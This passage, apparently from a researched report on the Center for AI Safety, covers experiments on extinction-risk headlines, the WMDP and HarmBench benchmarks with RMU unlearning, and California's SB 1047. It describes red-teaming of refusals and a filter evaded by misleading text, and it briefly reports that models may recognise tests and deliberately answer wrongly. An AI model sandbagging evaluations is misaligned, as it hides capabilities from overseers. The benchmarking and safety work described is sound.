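Three of the four groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

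In Study 1, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several things together, so they later asked separately about capability, likelihood within ten years and the significance of the impact. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, the group that read the warnings should give those harms lower ratings.

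The main estimates for the group that read about existential risks were:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
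| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

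The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and five of the six estimates for immediate harms also rose. The sixth fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which does not include a fall of that size. Study 3 was also larger and had each person rate every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

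In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity and suggests that some did not take the scenario literally.

The experiments are a limited test of the 2023 statement. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, a year after the statement had made news around the world. Hoes and Gilardi also measured public opinion, while many of the critics worried about governments and funders. Ministers have limited time and research agencies have limited money, so a new priority can displace an old one even if nobody becomes less concerned about the old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,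 who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to compare the money, staff and parliamentary time given to present harms before and after May 2023.

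## WMDP and HarmBench

In early 2024, less than a year after the extinction statement, CAIS researchers and their collaborators released two benchmarks that try to measure specific dangers of AI models. HarmBench, from February, tests how often a language model can be made to comply with harmful requests. WMDP, from March, tests how much a model knows about subjects closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Both score models much as MMLU and MATH do, but safety researchers want these scores to go down.

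### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. In October 2023 a White House executive order called for research into whether AI could help people develop such weapons, and companies and governments were already designing tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that these tests were mostly private, took a lot of manual work and covered only a few routes to an attack. A model that couldn't help with any of those routes could still help with another. Outside researchers also couldn't use the tests to develop safeguards.

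A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore sort knowledge into three levels. General science, such as what mitochondria do, is harmless and useful, so a model should keep it. Instructions for a weapon are too dangerous to publish. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, specialist knowledge that leads up to, closely resembles or forms part of the dangerous material. They expect a model without this knowledge to struggle with the instructions too.

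WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Developing the benchmark cost more than $200,000, whereas students had compiled MMLU largely from free practice exams.

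To keep hazards out of the public version, the team took three precautions:

1. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately.
2. Two further specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.
3. Outside lawyers helped to check the benchmark against US export controls.

The team held back 122 biology questions and later used them to test whether the public ones were good proxies. According to the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark*, the benchmark shrank after its release from 4,157 questions to 3,668, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

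### Removing the knowledge

Developers mainly prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the model, and a user who gets past the refusal can access it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge and keeps the rest. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside the benchmark.

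When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which the next layers build on. RMU retrains the model to scramble these lists for hazardous text and preserve them for ordinary text. It does this by minimising a loss with two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

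L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Here h_new(t) is the list for token t in the model being retrained, and h_old(t) is the list in an untouched copy. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much weight the ordinary text gets.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and c·u was (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 0) would add (1 − 6)² + (0 − 8)² = 89 to the forget term, and training would pull it towards (6, 8) regardless of its meaning. An ordinary token that drifted from (0, 2) to (0.5, 2) would add only 0.25 to the retain term, but multiplying by an α of 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for their smallest model, would raise this to 300. This weighting strongly discourages changes to the lists for ordinary text.

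An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the model towards representations meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked just as well, because the benefit came from making the numbers in the representations so large that later layers could not process them.

The researchers used biology papers and cybersecurity documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as ordinary text. They did not train on the WMDP questions, but the biology papers included those that the experts had used to write the questions. This made the test easier than removing a hazard that nobody had anticipated.

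Li and colleagues tried RMU on three models with public weights. The table shows their accuracy before and after, in per cent:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Guessing would score 25%, so Zephyr lost about 84% of its advantage over guessing in biology. The remaining 6 points are about five standard errors, too many to be explained by luck. The model may have kept some of the knowledge or ruled out implausible options without it. Three older unlearning methods did much worse. The best of them on biology left Zephyr at 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score to 51.2%.

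MMLU scores changed little overall but fell more in the subjects closest to the hazards. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65% to 45% on computer security. If all 57 subjects counted equally, these two falls would account for 0.8 points of the 1.0-point drop in the average. Virology has the most errors of any subject in MMLU's answer key, so its scores are only a rough guide. RMU would make a model less useful to virology students and to people who defend computer networks. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting vetted researchers use the original. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss.

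*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* (2024) acknowledges that its unlearning method, RMU, may hide knowledge more than erase it, and that it does not prevent misuse of models with public weights. Later studies, including *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), found that people could recover knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed.

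RMU still affects more than a model's multiple-choice answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) is generally critical of tests in this field, but found that hazardous free-text answers were harder to extract after RMU than after a rival method. RMU also did less damage to knowledge it was not meant to remove.

In 2026, researchers were still using WMDP and MMLU together to test unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's internal representations as it runs. The method lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and its MMLU score by less than a point. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with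 slightly higher MMLU scores. Both papers use small models, including Zephyr, from 2023, so they are weak evidence that unlearning would work on a frontier model.

### A standard test of refusals

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Companies had people do this by hand, which is slow, so researchers began to automate it, but they measured success in different ways. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. The length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardised, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Readers therefore could not tell from the papers which attacks or defences worked best.

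HarmBench consists of a list of harmful behaviours and a fixed procedure for testing them. To draw up the list, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. They tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons. The 510 behaviours are of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | What the model is asked to do |
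|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | Carry out a harmful request that needs no background |
| Contextual | 100 | Carry out a harmful request using material supplied with it |
| Copyright | 100 | Reproduce protected text |
| Multimodal | 110 | Carry out a harmful request about an image |

One contextual example gives a detailed profile of a voter and asks for a personal email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. Such requests are meant to capture harm that a search engine could not easily cause. To check this, one author searched Google for 20 random behaviours from each of three lists and found answers for about half of those from two older lists and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. With only 20 attempts, the true share of contextual behaviours with answers on Google could still be as high as 14%.

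The test has three steps:

1. A red-teaming method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts.
2. The model answers each prompt in up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, so that the result is repeatable.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer shows the behaviour.

The attack success rate is the share of prompts that work:

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y)

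Here y is the behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i, and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the answer and 0 if not. If the judge finds the behaviour in 3 of 20 answers, the rate is 15%.

Outside the copyright category, HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the content is wrong, as with faulty code. This keeps an incompetent model from looking safe, but it also means that the success rate measures a model's willingness to comply rather than the harm it could do.

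The judge is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.2% of answers, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 64% to 75% for the other judges tested. Researchers can download it for free and keep using the same version, whereas a company may change or withdraw its own model. For copyright tests, a separate program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

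Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences. Every method did badly against at least one model, but no model resisted them all. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness, though earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to break. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training matters much more than size. This fits the finding in "Safetywashing" that resistance to one kind of automated attack was not clearly related to general capability. HarmBench therefore seems to meet CAIS's own standard for safety research better than many older safety benchmarks.

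The paper also presents a defence, R2D2, which trains a model on hostile prompts that are continually updated during training. Attacks of the type used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust model. The judge's overall error rate is 7%, but it must be lower on plain refusals for the measured success rate to be this low. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike those in training, and the model scored 6.0 on a conversation test where a comparable model scored 6.5.

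### Who took them up

Researchers widely adopted HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits it with a clear threat model and reproducible scoring, which the field had lacked. The main judge in the Center for AI Safety's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* has about 13,500 downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

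HarmBench's most prominent official user was the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Center for AI Safety wrote afterwards that both institutes "relied on HarmBench", but the joint technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) names it only as the dataset for the American safeguard tests. The British institute ran its own safeguard tests separately. The US institute used HarmBench's behaviours but not its whole procedure, because it developed its own automatic grader.

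The institutes caution that their findings are preliminary and do not show whether the model is safe to release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, arguing that the results on biology and safeguards raised alarming questions.

The AI developer xAI has regularly used WMDP. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company manages severe risks, mentions WMDP as one of its benchmarks. WMDP also appears in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, along with a version of MASK, CAIS's honesty benchmark. Hendrycks has advised xAI, so its use of CAIS benchmarks is weaker evidence of their standing than use by an unconnected company would be.

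### Does a high score mean real danger?

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. WMDP is therefore most informative about weak models and models that have undergone unlearning. GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024, so even when the benchmark was new, it could provide little evidence that the leading models were safe.

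Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker could achieve with a model than with existing tools such as a search engine. WMDP cannot measure uplift because it involves no attackers and does not compare models with search engines. Its questions also had to be safe enough to publish. Li and colleagues note that a low-skilled person could find much of the material in some biology categories through routine online searches. A model that can supply only this material may save an attacker time, but it does not provide secret information.

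The case for the proxies therefore depends on their connection with more dangerous knowledge, which Li and colleagues tested with the 122 questions they had held back. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that a model that knows the public material tends to know the sensitive material too, but the evidence comes from one small model, and with 122 questions the standard error is about 4 points. The withheld questions are also multiple-choice, so they don't test whether either kind of knowledge would enable someone to build a weapon.

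A common objection is that attackers lack materials, equipment and laboratory skill more than facts. Li and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter less with automation and outsourcing, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. They add that knowing about deadlier threats raises the expected harm even if most attempts still fail. These are good reasons to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but they don't show how much added risk a given score indicates.

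A rising score is also hard to interpret. "Safetywashing" found that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions correlates closely with general capability, so a new model may score higher simply because it knows more biology. That knowledge could make the model more dangerous, but WMDP cannot separate an increase in general knowledge from an increase in danger.

In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI give a similar reason for avoiding benchmarks of textbook-type knowledge, without naming WMDP. Models were already at or near expert level on many such tests, so a few more points would be little evidence of risk. The US institute instead used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks that human experts had also answered. Without tools, Claude scored well below the experts in every area tested except reading tables. With software tools, it beat them on questions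 about DNA and protein sequences. This testing is closer to what a laboratory worker does, but it still doesn't measure whether Claude would help someone cause harm.

### Testing in 2026

LLM Stats' *WMDP* page, which tracks published scores, lists 84.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking but does not specify which questions the score covers. If it covers only biology, the gain over GPT-4 is less than 2 points, which would suggest that the test is close to saturation. If it covers all 3,668 questions, the gain is about 18 points, since GPT-4's average works out at about 66%. The page lists no other model.

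The same model scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*. This test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, which makes it more relevant to uplift, because an inexperienced attacker might lack that skill.

By August 2026, WMDP was one of several tests in xAI's assessments. The Grok 4.6 card lists it alongside the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and an open-ended test of laboratory protocols. The card's cybersecurity tests include practical ones such as CyberGym and CVE-Bench, in which models work on flaws in real software. Earlier that year, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assessed harmful manipulation, which WMDP does not cover.

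Leading companies had also changed their main safety argument by then. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped saying that their models lacked dangerous biology capabilities. They now said that their best models might have them, but that safeguards would prevent misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, likewise write that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

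Once a company accepts that its model may be dangerous, whether its safeguards work matters more than whether the model scores 84% or 90% on WMDP. HarmBench comes closer to testing this, although companies now also rely on filters outside the model. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when testers added text designed to mislead it.

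Safeguards can also be too strict. SpaceXAI argues that refusing legitimate biology questions slows work such as detecting outbreaks, and rates this risk as serious as that of helping someone with malicious aims. That judgement is contestable, since the company benefits when its model answers more questions, but RMU's effect on virology showed that the drawback is real.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model that recognised WMDP as a test might choose wrong answers on purpose, so even a low score might not mean the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

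## California's SB 1047

AI companies decide for themselves whether to run tests such as HarmBench and WMDP, and how to respond to the results. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, was one of three co-sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that formally back a bill and work with its author on the text and the campaign. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

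### Which models it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

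Whether this model also meets the cost condition depends on the price of computing. If each GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, the training takes about 83 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $167 million, so the bill covers the model. At $1 an hour it costs $83 million, and the same model is exempt. (The CAIS cluster for academics, with its 256 older chips, would have needed more than a century for this training run.)

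The bill set a lower threshold for fine-tuning. A company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. For the model above, reaching that amount of computation would take about 5 trillion more tokens, a quarter of the number used in its original training. Below the threshold, the original developer generally remained responsible for the modified version.

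That could be a heavy responsibility, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a lot. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after further training nearly a third as extensive as the original.

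The final text may also contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy includes copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but excludes those fine-tuned for less. That would exempt the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications, which are the easiest to make.

### Why the thresholds did not use benchmarks

In April, an early version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model likely to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. The second condition was meant to keep the law up to date as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

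The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sympathised with the aim but called the clause unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also complained that developers could not tell what the definition meant in practice. By June Wiener had dropped the clause and added the $100 million condition.

Wiener justified the compute threshold by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, although its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He said that the largest existing models, trained with about 10²⁵ operations, showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, and that nobody could rule out such capabilities in models ten times larger without testing them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same 10²⁶ threshold for reporting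 to the federal government, while the European Union had chosen 10²⁵.

Compute is also a more practical threshold than benchmark scores because the bill's first duties applied before training began, when a developer can estimate the number of operations and the cost but has no model to test. Benchmark scores are also easier to dispute, and benchmarks become saturated, so a law based on a fixed MMLU score could soon have covered models far from the frontier.

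The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for general capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. The Assembly committee's staff accepted that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be dangerous and that one trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless. The bill would therefore have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. Fixing the dollar threshold reassured small companies, but it also meant that the law would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

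### What developers would have had to do

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them
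- other harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 did not count a harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This is close to the idea of uplift.

Developers had duties at each stage:

| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that includes tests for critical harm |
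| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and add safeguards |
| Every year | Review the protocol, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, though they could black out trade secrets and dangerous details. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The standard was reasonable care, as in ordinary negligence law, and a court could compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. Companies that adopted stronger precautions might therefore have gradually raised the standard for the others.

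Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the state about violations or serious dangers. It also required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

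Only the attorney general could sue developers under the safety rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. For the $167 million model above, the maximum penalties would be about $17 million and $50 million. The final text also let the attorney general ask for a court order against any violation. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* that companies would be liable only for harm or imminent threats, which is true of the penalties but not of court orders.

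### CalCompute

The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, startups and others who could not afford their own. CAIS's cluster addressed the same shortage on a much smaller scale. The Senate committee's staff quoted a Washington Post report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs for all its work, while Meta planned to acquire 350,000.

The April version of the bill required the state's technology department to create CalCompute, a computing cluster. The final version only set up a 14-person group to plan the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California, and the group's work depended on funding in a later budget. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that private donations to the cluster would probably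 come from the companies the bill regulated and could give those companies influence over it. The final text still allowed such donations if the university hosted CalCompute.

### The co-sponsors

The other two co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with concentrated economic power, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute and assumes that CAIS provided technical expertise. Economic Security also argued for a rule requiring cloud companies and model developers to publish their prices and treat customers equally, but the final text does not include it.

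Wiener said his office had held hundreds of conversations about AI since early 2023 and had published a detailed outline of the bill that September. Accounts differ on how much of the text CAIS wrote:

- Pirate Wires, a technology publication, wrote in July 2024 that the Action Fund "in all but name" wrote the bill.
- Metz reported that CAIS "helped write" it.
- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, as someone who had "helped shape" it.
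- Calvin described the fund's contribution as "technical advising" and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a co-sponsor can draft much of a bill while the legislator decides what goes into it. Pirate Wires, which was investigating Hendrycks's stake in the AI security company Gray Swan, based its claim mainly on Calvin's description and Hendrycks's detailed knowledge of the bill. It did not produce drafts showing who wrote which passages. Even if CAIS wrote most of the first version, two Assembly committees and Anthropic later contributed to major changes.

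Calvin said that the Action Fund was created partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking CAIS for help. The fund was legally formed in July 2023, two months before Wiener published his outline, which fits this account. Calvin also said that a 501(c)(3) charity cannot do such direct policy work, but charities may lobby within limits.

Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he told legislators about GELU, his widely used benchmarks and WMDP, and said that technical research alone would not be enough. His research served as a credential for a political argument. CAIS's letter to the Senate committee relied instead on the extinction statement and recent warnings from other experts.

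Hendrycks introduced himself as the director of CAIS and called the Action Fund its "sister organization". The Senate committee's analysis lists the fund as the bill's sponsor but elsewhere names CAIS itself. Neither detail suggests a breach of the lobbying limits, but the public could easily see the two groups as one organisation.

### Amendments and votes

The bill changed a great deal between April and August:

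| | April | June, after committee changes | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations or similar benchmark performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million condition for fine-tuning |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Enough to prevent critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
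| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, without the division |
| Independent audits | As appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

The exemption had caused particular confusion. A developer could claim it before training by certifying that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate committee's staff replied that developers who could not certify a model could still train it if they took precautions. The Assembly committee agreed with the chamber that the exemption made little sense, but removed it, so every covered model had to undergo a risk assessment.

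Wiener made the last large changes in mid-August, partly in response to Anthropic. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. He had complained that opponents were using the perjury clause to frighten developers with prison, although it applied only to people who deliberately lied. The final bill still created a Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve new regulations, although some news outlets reported he had dropped the plan for a new regulator altogether.

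The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Bustamante gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, perhaps because members can change their votes after the roll call.

### Objections and replies

Critics feared that SB 1047 would make it too risky for developers to publish their models' weights, because anyone can copy and modify published weights and the developer cannot take them back. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of several technology companies, predicted that within a year everyone would be using foreign open models, probably Chinese ones. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that the bill would encourage companies to keep their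 models closed.

Wiener and the Assembly committee replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which answers the fear of a compulsory "kill switch" in every downloaded model. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care to stop modified copies from causing critical harm, and a developer that published weights would have had few ways to do this after release. In 2024, CAIS was working on a technical solution, safeguards for open models that would survive fine-tuning. It said that reliably removing hazardous knowledge would make open models much more viable, which implies that the problem was still unsolved.

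Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making engine designers certify that nobody could use their engines to build an unreasonably dangerous car. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, whereas under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only for specific failures. Bennett's comparison became less apt when the bill's standard changed to reasonable care, because developers no longer had to guarantee anything. However, the bill added to existing liability without replacing any of it, so developers had good reason to see it as a new legal risk.

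Meta and Google argued that the law should target people who use AI to cause harm instead of regulating the models themselves, Fortune (2024) reported. This makes sense for a hospital or an employer, which the state can inspect and fine. It works less well against terrorists, who will not follow California's regulations. Astral Codex Ten argued that a developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent an attack. This reasoning suits a bill focused on mass casualties and very large losses better than it would suit a general law on AI.

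The Chamber of Progress said that the bill would protect the largest companies from competition, and Bennett argued that startups would lose access to the best models to build on. Zvi replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that almost nothing in the bill applied to a company spending less than $100 million on training compute. This is a strong answer about direct costs, but it does not rule out the indirect effect Bennett described, which would depend on whether large developers withheld models because of the law.

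The Chamber of Progress also dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". The Senate committee's staff responded by citing the extinction statement and quoting Hinton and Bengio. This is one of the clearest documented uses of the statement in lawmaking, though the statement was evidence only that experts were concerned.

### Companies, donors and polls

The large AI companies were divided. Anthropic had reservations about earlier versions, but after the August amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company still worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. Some accounts list Anthropic as a supporter, although its letter did not fully endorse the bill.

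OpenAI opposed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Meta were concerned it would stifle innovation in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate in 2023 that it was "vital" for companies with the most powerful models to follow safety requirements, including outside testing before release. Supporters used such statements to argue that SB 1047 mostly turned existing promises into law, though a company can support regulation in general and still object to a particular state bill. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI.

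OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which weakens the theory that big AI companies devised it to keep out competitors. Other opponents included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the political pressure on Newsom to wealthy investors, especially Ron Conway, a major donor who had helped Newsom fight off a recall election. The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill as sources, and Conway's lobbying does not prove that he changed Newsom's mind. Hendrycks later blamed companies for blocking narrow rules on AI.

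Both sides also cited polls. Supporters complained that a poll by opponents had used loaded wording that emphasised bureaucracy and harm to innovation. People from the two sides then agreed on neutral wording for a new poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. CAIS and its allies continued to claim that 77% of California voters supported it. The 62% figure is the better estimate because both sides had a say in the question. Most respondents had probably not followed the arguments over compute thresholds and liability, so the poll is better evidence of support for some regulation than for this bill.

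By the end, the coalition behind the bill included more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and several trade unions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also joined, though many of its members were more worried about AI copying their work than about mass casualties. CAIS reported that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

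### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and even that the state might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing. He gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

1. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
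2. It ignored how people used a model, so it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions" without asking whether the setting was risky or involved sensitive data.
3. It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first reason supports a wider law, while the second supports a more selective one. They are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate risky uses of models of any size, but such a law would have been very different from SB 1047 and could have affected many more companies. In a joint statement with the co-sponsors, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed Newsom's advice while there was still time to change the text.

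Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody sincerely opposed the bill for leaving out small models. But the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already made that argument in April, when it wrote that small models could present greater risks than large ones. The coalition was not asking for stricter regulation, but it had identified a real weakness, which Wiener had made worse by dropping the benchmark clause.

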